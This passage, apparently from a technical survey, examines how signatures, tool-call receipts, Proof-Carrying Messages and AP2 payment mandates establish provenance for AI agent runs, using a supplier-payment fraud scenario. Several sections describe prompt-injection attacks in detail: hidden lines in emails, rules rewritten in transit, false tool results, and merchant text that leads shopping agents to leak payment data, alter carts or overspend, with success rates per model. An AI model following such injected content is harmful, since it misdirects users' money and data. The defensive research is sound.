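The same trick appeared in June 2026, when OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) listed a malicious package that imitated the official Postgres MCP server. Attestation would be more useful in a case like OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), which lists three malicious versions of the MCP server package from Postman, an unrelated developer-tools company. OSV links them to a worm that spread through npm in November 2025. The package name was genuine, so users could already have known the right repository. An attacker with only stolen upload credentials could not have produced a valid L3 attestation for that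 repository.

### An agent run as a build

Like a build, an agent run turns inputs into an output that others rely on. For the research agent, the materials are the request and the emails, and the product is the summary. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may word its answer differently on every run, whereas a build follows declared steps and often gives the same output each time.

| Idea | In a software build | In an agent run |
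|---|---|---|
| Declared parameters | Repository and version | Task, model, system prompt, tools and permissions |
| Materials | Source files and libraries | Prompts, emails and tool results, if something records them all |
| Products | The package | The summary and any actions |
| Platform as signer | The build service signs | The agent's platform signs, outside the agent's control |
| Layout fixed in advance | Release, build, package | Fails, because the steps are unknown |
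| Independent repetition | Hashes can match | Fails for free text |

The objection works against in-toto's layout but much less against SLSA. In SLSA's build model, the platform starts from declared parameters, and the build may then take arbitrary steps, including downloading more files. SLSA doesn't require repeatable output, and it advises against listing a build's commands as parameters because they change each time and nobody can say in advance what they should be. An agent platform could likewise declare the task and permissions without specifying the steps.

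The rule that the platform signs also works well for agents. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, describes an in-toto statement that a platform signs when an agent finishes its work. The statement names the model and an accountable person, and it can list the tools and hashes of the session logs. The agent's tools can't reach the logs or the signing key, so the agent can't alter the record of what it did. The proposal does not report the system in operation.

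Ghosh applies the same principle to individual tool results. A result can prove a claim if a separate program ran the tool and reported the outcome, but not if the agent reported it. In his tests, all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's report stayed unproven. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) bases the platform's statement on hardware attestation. After a run, its system, Omega, measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with earlier ones of the models and other components.

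Materials are harder to carry over. Matching hashes could show that the research agent received exactly the email that the mail tool returned, but SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at L3. This is enough for most builds because the main source code is already a declared parameter. The research agent's most important input, however, is an email it finds halfway through the run, so the platform would have to route every tool call through a recorder. Because a recorder captures only the calls that reach it, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, the record could have a valid signature and still be missing a session.

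Vendor B could declare a fixed layout in which its agent makes one search, reads one email and writes a summary, but an honest run might need four searches and a PDF attachment. in-toto treats added, missing and reordered steps as failures, so it would reject that run. If Vendor B loosened the layout to allow any number of searches in any order, it would also accept the run in which a hidden instruction made the model leave out the older account number, because the steps would look the same as in an honest run.

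Repeating a step has a similar problem. An in-toto layout can require several parties to perform a step and report the same product, but two research agents will rarely write identical summaries. Comparing only the account numbers in the summaries would catch some random errors, but if both agents read the same forged email, they would agree on the wrong number.

Kainan and Hershman replace the layout with rules that a separate program applies to the finished record. The program checks the signature and the log hashes, then looks for an approved model, a recorded human review or a forbidden operation. For the supplier payment, a rule could block the bank order unless the record contained the employee's approval of that account number. Comparing fields in the record can't show whether the agent kept to its task, so Kainan and Hershman suggest that another model could read the logs and issue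 a signed verdict. The signature would identify the evaluator, but the verdict could still be wrong, especially if the logs contained text that misled the first model.

Their format also lets a company omit session logs that contain another company's product secrets. Vendor B might well use this option to protect the workings of its research agent. The assistant would then receive a signed statement about the run and its result, but could not inspect the emails behind the account number.

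## How are tool results and agent messages signed?

Vendor B's platform could sign one statement about the research agent's whole run, but the assistant acts on a single message, and the research agent acts on individual tool results. Several designs therefore sign each message or tool call. They differ mainly in who holds the signing key, because a sender's signature doesn't prove that the sender is telling the truth.

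### A signed envelope around each message

The simplest design wraps a message in an envelope containing the sender, the recipient, the time, a hash of the content, a nonce (a random value the sender uses only once) and the sender's signature. The receiver stores the nonces it has seen and rejects any repeats, so an attacker can't reuse a copy of a signed payment order.

Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, specifies an envelope of this kind for MCP. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, first published in March 2026 and revised in August, and the IETF has not endorsed it. To sign the mail tool's result, vendor C's software would take these steps:

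1. It canonicalizes the complete MCP message under RFC 8785 and hashes it.
2. It generates a nonce of 16 random bytes and notes the time.
3. It puts the hash, the nonce, the time and the identifier of its "passport" into a small record, and signs that record. The passport is a signed credential that ties vendor C's public key to a name and a web address.
4. It attaches the signature, nonce, time and passport identifier to the message in an extra field, which software without MCPS ignores.

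By default, the receiver rejects any message more than five minutes old, but allows an extra minute for inaccurate clocks, so it needs to remember a nonce for only six minutes. It then looks up the passport, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

An MCPS receiver that looks for replays by comparing whole messages can miss a copy whose signature has been altered. MCPS uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme in which a signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). Whenever (*r*, *s*) is valid, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a public constant, and anybody can compute the second pair without the private key. Sharif requires receivers to compare nonces rather than whole messages, and signers to use the smaller of the two *s* values.

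The signed record has no field for the recipient. This matters little for requests, because a client's passport is valid for only one server address. But a server's passport contains the server's own address, so a signed result doesn't show which customer it was for. A faulty or malicious gateway could deliver one customer's result to another within the time limit, if the two requests had the same message number. MCPS has an optional field that ties a signature to one TLS connection, but that check would fail even with an honest gateway, because gateways end one connection and open another.

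A signed result also leaves out the request. MCP matches the two by an ID number, so vendor C's signature covers the text of the email but not the search that found it. If vendor B forwarded the whole signed message, the assistant could verify that vendor C had returned this email, but not whether the research agent had searched for the supplier's latest message or for one from last year.

The August revision relies on MCP's opening handshake, which the July version of MCP removed. Clients and servers exchange their passports in the handshake, and MCPS also uses it to detect an attacker who strips out the MCPS fields so that both sides fall back to unsigned messages. Sharif would have to move both functions elsewhere before MCPS could work with the July version.

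### HTTP Message Signatures

RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024, defines how to sign HTTP requests and responses. The sender chooses which parts to sign, typically the method, target address, some headers and a digest of the body. According to Ghosh, several agent schemes use it, including one from Visa. These schemes add a time limit and a list of used nonces.

This choice lets a gateway read the signed headers to route a call, and add an unsigned header of its own, without breaking the signature. If the gateway changes a signed part, the signature fails and somebody has to sign again. Usually only the gateway can do that, and the receiver then has to trust the gateway about what the original sender wrote.

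The digest covers the exact bytes of the body, so even a gateway that reorders JSON fields breaks the signature. The canonical hash in MCPS would stay the same. MCPS also works without HTTP, for example between an agent and a tool on the same computer.

### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt records one tool call, with a hash of the input and a hash of the output. If vendor B had a receipt for the mail search, the input hash would fix the search terms and the output hash would fix the text that came back, so vendor B could not later substitute a different email. The receipt doesn't contain the text, so anyone checking the receipt needs the text as well. If the search returned three emails in one result, the hash covers them together, and vendor B has to show all three to prove what one said. The receipt does not cover the summary, which the model writes after the call.

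In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's runtime (the software around the model) signs the receipt. The model can't access the signing key, so it can't produce a receipt for a call that never happened. But the signature is an HMAC, a keyed hash that uses the same secret for signing and checking. For vendor A to check vendor B's receipts, vendor B would have to share this secret, which would also let vendor A forge them. This design suits a company that wants to detect results made up by its own model.

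*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key out of the agent's process. A proxy starts each tool server and relays all traffic between it and the agent. The proxy signs every receipt with a private key and adds the receipt to a Merkle log. It also removes the key from the settings that the tool server inherits. Other companies can check the receipts with the public key. The receipts distinguish calls that the server rejected from calls that ran and failed. If the server crashes during a call, the proxy records the call as executed but unsuccessful, which is useful when a payment may already have gone out.

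Epistemic Guard can translate its receipts into AER-1, a portable receipt format described in an Internet-Draft by Brennan Zambo. The translated receipt keeps the arguments, outcome and hashes, but the signature and the order of calls stay in Epistemic Guard's own log. A company that received only the translated receipt would therefore lack the signature that proves who made it. The software handled all 58 of AER-1's official test cases correctly and, in a separate test, rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

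Epistemic Guard sorts content into seven classes by origin, and its public interface has no function for signing two of them, model prose and untrusted text from tools. Its memory database accepts only signed entries, so a model can't save its own account of events as an established fact. In tests, the database rejected all 50 attempts to store model prose and all 50 entries with forged keys.

This rule seems right, but it leaves the research agent's summary unsigned. Maxwell uses a small language model to check whether an agent's claims about completed actions match its receipts. On 60 replies from live runs, the model caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. It checks only claims that an action took place, so it would miss a wrong account number in a summary.

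The proxy misses calls that don't pass through it, such as shell commands. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader check, in which three separate programs record the agent's MCP traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the run, another program compares these recordings with the agent's own report and scores how well they agree.

Even a complete set of receipts proves only what the tool server returned. Maxwell acknowledges that a server can report a success that never happened and still get a valid receipt for it.

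Model providers sign some model-written text. For example, Anthropic's developer interface returns a model's reasoning in separate blocks, each with a signature. When the application continues the conversation after a tool call, it sends the blocks back unchanged, and Anthropic can check that its model wrote them and that nobody edited them. The signature is for the provider's own use, so the assistant could not use it to check reasoning from vendor B's model. It also does not show whether the reasoning is correct or describes how the model really reached its answer.

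### Receipts from the service

The service that handles a request could also sign a receipt for it. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service performs or refuses the request, writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted version and submits it to a transparency log. The owner can later search the log for a hash of the agent's access token and find the receipts for every call that services logged under that token. The agent can't hide those calls by leaving them out of its own records.

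For the supplier payment, vendor C would sign the receipt, which is better evidence than a recording by vendor B. But the receipt is encrypted for the research agent's owner, so the assistant can't read it. The design also requires every service to support receipts, whereas a proxy works with services that don't.

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls* (xkumakichi, 2026), another Internet-Draft, lets the caller add a second signature to the same record. If vendors B and C both sign, neither can later present a different version of the call without contradicting its own signature. The second signature adds little when one company runs both the agent and the tool.

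### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) connects receipts to the claims in a message. In the refund case, one agent tells another that Alice approved the refund and that the refund tests passed. PCM lets the receiver check each claim against records that the sending agent could not write.

The central component is a signer, a separate service that holds all the keys and keeps a Merkle log. It works as follows:

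1. The agent reports every tool call to the signer before making it. The signer allows it, flags it, denies it or asks a person, and logs the decision.
2. The signer logs the result and marks its source. If the agent ran the tool itself, the result is T1, the agent's own report. If a separate executor or gateway ran the tool and reported the outcome over its own connection, the result is T2.
3. The agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support its claims, with proofs that they are in the log. The signer checks that the sender field names the agent that is asking, adds the time and a nonce, and signs everything together.
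4. The receiver checks all of this offline, with signer keys that it already trusts.

An agent can write "T2" inside its own result, but this has no effect because the receiver reads the mark from a field that only the signer can set.

Each claim is then proven, unproven or failed:

| Evidence for "the refund tests passed" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An executor ran exactly this test command, and it succeeded | Proven |
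| There is no evidence, or only the agent's own report | Unproven |
| The executor's record shows that the tests failed | Failed |
| The evidence does not verify | Failed |
| The command was `pytest; true`, which reports success whatever the tests do | Failed, with or without evidence |

The receiver rejects a message if any claim fails or if the signature, replay or approval checks fail. It accepts the message outright only if every claim is proven, including any required for that kind of request. Otherwise it returns "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven parts as unverified statements by the sender. An honest sender is therefore not treated as lying just because evidence is missing. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 were marked accept-unproven.

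Checking approvals is harder than it sounds because agents name their own calls. An agent could give the name `refund-81-approved` to a call that reads a file, get Alice to approve it, and then claim that she approved refund 81. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question the signer asked her, and the logged decision that names the actual tool. When a request requires approval, the receiver also checks that the approval covers that particular request. The agent can reveal the arguments of that one call without revealing those of its other calls.

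The current version has only four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a given host, and that it wrote a given file. Vendor B might be able to prove that its agent connected to vendor C's server, but not what the email said. The evidence must also come from the sender's own run, so the assistant could not use vendor B's proof to support its own claim to the bank.

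Who runs the signer matters just as much. If vendor B runs it, the signer protects the assistant against a research agent misled by a hidden instruction, but not against a dishonest vendor B. Anyone who stole the signer's key could forge messages, approvals and log records, because one key signs all three.

### Approvals that can only narrow

PCM also lets one agent pass limited authority to another. The chain of delegation has to start with a named person. Suppose Alice allows an agent to refund up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour and to delegate that authority. The signer turns her approval into a signed grant. The agent can then ask the signer for a second grant that lets another agent refund up to $120 on order 81.

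The signer issues the second grant only if it is at least as strict as the first in every respect. If *C*<sub>0</sub> stands for the conditions Alice approved, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C<sub>n</sub>* for those of the later grants, and Sat(*C*) for all the requests that meet conditions *C*, then

Sat(*C<sub>n</sub>*) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(*C*<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ Sat(*C*<sub>0</sub>).

A grant that lowered the limit to $120 but left out the order number would break this rule, since it would allow refunds on other orders. The comparison takes conditions one at a time so that every implementation reaches the same answer. It therefore does not recognise that "at least 81" and "at most 81" together mean "exactly 81". The receiver repeats the whole check. Ghosh tested this by signing 11 grants that a correct signer would have refused, and the receiver rejected them all.

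Nobody can revoke a grant, so the first one in a chain lasts at most 24 hours. The same key must also sign the message and all its grants, which is a bigger obstacle for the supplier payment. If the employee gave her approval through vendor A's signer, a message from vendor B's signer could not use it. The two vendors would have to share a signer, and few competitors are likely to want that.

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, instead has the user sign with her own key. The employee would sign a record that sets the task's scope and a time window, and includes a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent and a commitment to the state of the model. This record goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. Vendor B or the bank could then verify her permission without relying on vendor A, and changed instructions would no longer match the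 hash. But the employee would need to look after a private key and understand what she was signing. Her signature could also authorise payment of the invoice without settling which account belongs to the supplier.

### The PCM benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them false. The messages came from real runs in which agents executed test suites, fetched pages from a local server, wrote files and asked people for approval. The false messages fell into 16 classes, such as invented events, edited records, replays and widened grants. The program that generated the messages labelled them according to what had happened.

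PCM accepted 10 of the false messages, or 1.4%. It rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as accept-unproven. Ghosh also modelled what a receiver could check under six existing protocols:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 with a signed agent card | 712 |
| uAgents, which signs a message envelope | 702 |
| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | 682 |
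| SCITT, an IETF design for logging signed statements | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 payment mandates | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

SCITT caught many forged records, but a sender could still cite a genuine record to support a false claim because SCITT has no rule that connects claims to records.

Ghosh built the protocol, the benchmark and the models of the competing protocols, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. He also modeled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. Those protocols mostly serve other purposes. A payment mandate, for example, isn't meant to show whether a software test passed, but 450 of the false messages concerned tests, hosts or files.

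The score of 10 also came after repairs. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Six used approval for a smaller or different request, such as a $5 approval for a $50 refund. Another seven relied on ambiguous internet addresses. The test computer read `0127.0.0.1` as 127.0.0.1 and connected there, but the PCM verifier read `0127` as a base-eight number and accepted a claim that the agent had reached 87.0.0.1. Ghosh fixed both problems and added more messages, so the final score partly measures how well PCM handles attacks he had already found.

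PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set before the first run. He had aimed for no accepted lies and for proof of at least 99% of honest claims, but PCM proved only 76 of 78 honest claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a server that returned "page not found". The log recorded this as a failed call, so the receiver rejected an honest message. PCM left self-reported claims unproven and met the target that two separately written verifiers agree on every message.

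The overhead looks modest. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without the evidence, and one with three claims is 11.7 kilobytes. Verification takes about a millisecond, and none of the evidence has to enter the model's context. The sender may have to wait about a second for the signer's log to cover its latest call.

All 10 false messages that PCM accepted in the final run relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite passed, somebody changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, and a PCM claim covers only whether an event took place, not whether its result still holds.

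A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, although a test result can become out of date within seconds. For a file, it can compare the hash in the claim with the hash of the file it has. Ghosh's planned fix is for the sender to include every later record from the same run, each about a kilobyte, so that the receiver can see the later failure. This would not reveal changes made by another program or a failure in a different run. The supplier payment has the same weakness, since an unaltered email from last year could contain an account that the supplier has since closed.

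## Does a valid signature make content trustworthy?

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed these exact bytes. If that key belongs to the named source, the content is authentic. Content is trustworthy if the receiver has good reason to rely on it for a given purpose, and authenticity is only part of such a reason. Even if every holder in the supplier payment example signs what it passes on and every signature verifies, the payment can still go wrong in several ways.

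Content with a valid signature may still be false. For example, vendor C may sign the text of an email that a fraudster wrote. Someone may also have manipulated the signer. A hidden line in the email could mislead vendor B's model, and vendor B's platform would sign the resulting summary as usual. Finally, the signer may have no right to give the instruction, as when the supplier signs a genuine email asking the assistant to skip the second approval.

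### An experiment with signed requirements

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured how much a signature helps when agents pass a user's requirements to one another. In their test system, an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for two workers and a merger, none of which sees the request. Each worker proposes values for its own settings, and the merger combines the proposals into a final decision. In one IT access task, a vendor must not get VPN access if the request goes through a security review. The user's request also states preferences that favour breaking this rule, so a merger that never receives the rule will tend to break it.

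The attacks take place after the orchestrator has written the brief:

- A relay rewrites the rule on its way to the other agents, for example from "must" to "should ideally".
- A tool tells one worker that the user has revised the rule.
- A tool tells the merger that the rule is only advisory.

The researchers also ran the tasks with no attacker, and with a model that shortened the brief in transit.

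The brief could be free text, a structured list in JSON, or a manifest. For a manifest, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a version that a program can evaluate. Ordinary code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, signs the rest with a key that no model can see, and later tests the merger's decision against all of the signed items. If the decision violates any of them, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the second attempt also fails, the system refuses to act.

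The experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, produced 1,440 trajectories, or complete runs, by testing 48 tasks under five conditions with six kinds of handoff. The table gives the share of unsafe commits, which are decisions the system carried out even though they broke at least one requirement.

| Handoff | No attacker | Rule rewritten in transit | False tool result to a worker | False tool result to the merger |
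|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured list | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured list, decision checked by a model | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest, decision checked by a program | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest, decision checked by a program | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest with a list known to be correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

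Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured lists to 9.0% with signed manifests. Much of this drop comes from the program that checks the decision, which the plain structured list lacks. Compared with leaving the manifest unsigned, signing it made a difference only when the relay rewrote the rule. The program enforced the forged rule when the manifest was unsigned, but signing let the receiver reject every altered manifest, as any sound signature scheme guarantees. The system completed none of the tasks with rejected manifests.

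Refusals also account for much of the improvement in the other columns. With no attacker, the system made the correct decision in 43.8% of runs with either structured lists or signed manifests, but with signed manifests it refused to act in another 39.6%.

Two other models, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and gemma-4-12b from Google, rarely broke a requirement with structured lists unless somebody tampered with the list in transit. When the relay rewrote the rule in a manifest, unsafe commits fell from 50.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 91.7% for gemma-4-12b with unsigned manifests to zero with signed ones. With no attacker, both models did slightly worse with signed manifests than with structured lists (11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b). The orchestrator had recorded some requirements wrongly, and the program enforced those mistakes.

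### Injection before signing

The code signs the manifest after the orchestrator has read the request, so Chen and colleagues next attacked the request. They added one line that withdrew the target requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The quotation check could not stop this because the injected line was now part of the text the orchestrator could quote.

| Model | Tasks | Structured list: unsafe commits without and with injection | Signed manifest: unsafe commits without and with injection |
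|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 56.2% → 79.2% | 14.6% → 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 2.8% → 72.2% | 11.1% → 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8.3% → 97.2% | 16.7% → 97.2% |

All the signatures were valid, but every unsafe commit with a signed manifest came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it.

The same could happen with the supplier payment. The employee might write "pay only into the account named in the contract" and paste in the supplier's latest email as background. If the email claims that this restriction no longer applies, the assistant may drop it and sign a list of requirements without it. The signature would still pass every later agent's check.

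Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for the step between reading the request and signing the manifest, and they implemented six in a program. Each item in the manifest must quote the user's own text in the request, not forwarded material. An item counts as mandatory only if the sentence it quotes contains a word such as "must". Every sentence with such a word needs a matching item, and exceptions must stay attached to the requirements they modify. If any check fails, the program does not sign the manifest. The other two rules, which are untested, would have a person confirm requirements with irreversible effects and would store enough information to repeat the checks later.

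When applied to the recorded runs, the program blocked all 76 unsafe commits that had followed an injection. It also refused 45.8% of benign requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Only 4 of the 22 benign requests it refused with Qwen3-8B would have led to a correct decision. Another 7 would have led to an unsafe decision, and 11 had already failed or ended in a refusal. The share of correct decisions fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, by 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b and not at all for gemma-4-12b.

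The perfect score against injection is a best case, because some of the program's word lists came from the attack templates. An attacker could use words that aren't on the lists, or get the orchestrator to quote a sentence correctly but change a number in the machine-readable version, which the program does not compare with the quotation.

The experiment's tasks were also synthetic, with only three settings and two requirements each, and all three main models are small. A further test on 12 tasks with a low-cost OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave a similar result, but the researchers tested no flagship model. Stronger models may well resist these simple injections more often, so the percentages may not carry over to them. The weakness doesn't depend on the model's size, since code that signs whatever a model extracts will also sign a manipulated extraction. The researchers fixed their main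 hypotheses in advance and published their code and data. All four work at American universities, and two also list an affiliation with Accentrust.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Payments are where this problem has received the most attention. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents buy things for people. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed authorisations. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

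1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises paying for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can use them for a different one.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, shows the user what she is about to approve and obtains her signature.
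4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this checkout.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate and has its payment processor take the money. Signed receipts record whether each mandate was successful.

If the user will be away, she signs open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and constraints, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. The agent later signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and credential provider check them against her constraints.

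One of AP2's motivating questions is how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects the user's true intent. Mandates solve this problem only partly. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of prompt injection against AP2, notes that the protocol doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

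### Valid mandates for unwanted purchases

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a malicious merchant can achieve through its product descriptions. They used AP2's own reference software with Gemini Flash-Lite, the model family that AP2's sample agents use by default. An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of 50 trials, and an instruction to tamper with the cart, for example by adding an item or changing a price, worked in 56% of 50. Before two rounds of rewording, the same instructions had worked in 32% and 14% of trials, respectively.

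One attack contains no instruction, only a claim in the merchant's text, for example that the cheaper of two suitable products has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The newer Flash-Lite model chose the expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials, and the older one in 23.3%. The other 15 Google models fell between these figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2%, often because it tried to check availability first. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials where the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve where the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page.

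The user may still see the cart before she signs, but it doesn't show that the agent passed over a cheaper match because of the merchant's claim. The product and price are the same as in the listing, so the resulting mandates are valid and accurately record a purchase she did not want.

Louck and colleagues propose checks that compare the signed cart with the products and prices the agent saw. These checks catch altered carts but accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims about products. A further rule requires the user's confirmation whenever she has set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68 carts, but also all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product without a stated budget. It would not flag a promoted product that costs no more than the alternative.

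AP2's own constraints can block some attacks. When the researchers applied them to recorded outcomes, a list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum amount rejected all 534 inflated prices. All 597 unrequested extras passed because they left the total unchanged. These constraints work only if somebody sets them, and the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty.

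A fraudster could use the same approach in the supplier payment by writing, "Our old account has closed, and we now use the one below." This is a factual claim rather than an instruction, so a model trained only to ignore injected instructions would not have learned to ignore it. A spending limit would not help either, because he asks for the exact amount on the invoice. A list of permitted accounts would stop him, unless the company compiled it from similar emails.

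*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the constraints themselves can be wrong. It catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50 and will be away during the purchase. One of the shopping agent's components should block any mandate that exceeds her request, but a careless change to its prompt lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns that range without naming a payee. The agent uses this to create an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

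Here the mandate accurately recorded what the user approved, but not what she had asked for. Aviv and colleagues recommend that software track which text came from the merchant and never accept that text as a reason to raise a limit. They also recommend that the trusted surface reject any limit above the user's own. Their demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how common it would be. The attack requires several failures at once, and they ran it on a system they built because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

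### What signatures are still good for

People who favour signing can accept all of these results, because they don't need a signature to establish truth. They can point to tampering in transit, where Chen and colleagues found that signing reduced unsafe commits from 79.2% to zero. For this to work, the signer must keep the key away from the model, the receiver must reject content whose signature is missing or invalid, and every program in between must pass on the signed bytes unchanged.

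Signatures also help after something has gone wrong. AP2 describes how to combine mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, and a company can stop accepting the keys of a vendor whose agent has misbehaved. Assigning blame is possible only if someone keeps the records, others can still verify old signatures after the signer changes keys, and each key identifies the responsible party. AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving evidence outside its scope. Aviv and colleagues also warn that a marketplace's signature can hide the seller who actually set the terms. Revoking a key can prevent further bad payments if someone notices the problem and every receiver hears of it in time, but it doesn't recover money already paid.

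The attacks on AP2 are even a reason to sign more content. The merchant's false claim about the cheaper product caused the purchase, but the mandates don't include that claim, so they make only the user and her agent look responsible. If merchants had to sign their product descriptions and agents kept copies, the user could prove what the merchant had told her agent.

A receiver can also apply different rules to different signers. For example, the company could accept new bank details only from its own supplier register and respond to every email about them, signed or not, by calling the supplier on a known number. The receiver needs a reliable link between each key and a named party, and a list of what that party may decide. Ordinary code should enforce the list, as the research systems CaMeL and FIDES do with their rules, because injected text could cause a model to ignore it. The assistant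 would also need to know whether the account number came from the register or from an email, which vendor B's signature on the summary does not show.

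## What can data lineage models record about an agent run?

In database research, the lineage of a piece of data is the record of which inputs and processing steps produced it. Researchers were studying how to trace lineage long before AI agents existed, because one line of a report may combine rows from many tables.

### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Suppose the company keeps bank details in three tables, each with one row for the supplier:

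| Row | Table | Supplier | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | Emails | S-118 | 4471 |
| *p* | Web pages | S-118 | 4471 |
| *c* | Contracts | S-118 | 4471 |

A query returns an account number if the number appears both in an email and on a page of the supplier's website, or if it appears in a contract. In this example, the query returns 4471.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for such an answer. Where-provenance lists the cells from which the query copied the value. If the query takes the number from the email whenever the email and web page agree, these are the account cells in rows *e* and *c*. Why-provenance lists the rows that justify the answer. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as any set of rows that is enough to produce the answer. The why-provenance of 4471 consists of two witnesses,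 {*e*, *p*} and {*c*}. The web page belongs to a witness even though the query copied nothing from it.

A programmer could instead copy the number from the web page, since the query requires the page and the email to match. The answer would be the same, but its where-provenance would be *p* and *c*. Cheney and colleagues show that why- and how-provenance can also differ between equivalent queries. Two vendors could therefore compute the same answer from the same data and correctly report different provenance.

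How-provenance describes how the rows combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each row a variable and build a polynomial as the query runs. Green and Tannen, in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, note that queries use data either jointly or as alternatives. Multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternatives, so the account number has the polynomial *e*·*p* + *c*. If the company stops trusting the email, it sets *e* to zero:

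0·*p* + *c* = *c*

The answer still has support because the contract is sufficient on its own. If the company also distrusts the contract, the polynomial becomes zero, which means the answer has no support left.

A plain list of contributing rows could not show this, because an answer that needed all three rows would have the same list. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers both come from rows *r* and *s*, but the first has the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs* and the second has 2*s*² + *rs*. Setting *r* to zero removes all support for the first answer but leaves 2*s*² for the second.

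In the bank example, the company could have reached the same conclusion by crossing out every witness containing *e*. The polynomial also records how often the query used each row. Suppose a stricter query asks for two matching emails, but the programmer forgets to require two different ones. A single email then matches itself, and the programmer can see the mistake from the polynomial *e*². The why-provenance would be {*e*}, the same as for a query that needed only one email.

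The word "semiring" refers to the rules for these calculations, which are those of ordinary algebra without subtraction. Green and colleagues proved that the usual laws of such queries, for example that the order of tables in a union doesn't matter, hold for labelled rows exactly when the labels follow these rules. This means that a database can compute the polynomial once and insert different kinds of values later:

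| Meaning of each variable | Meaning of · and + | Example | Value of *e*·*p* + *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the company trusts the row | And, or | Only the email is untrusted | Trusted |
| Number of copies of the row | Times, plus | Two emails, one page, one contract | 3 ways to get the answer |
| The event that the row is genuine | Both happen, at least one happens | Probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.94 |

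The last row assumes that the three events are independent, which would be a poor assumption if one fraudster could have written both the email and the web page.

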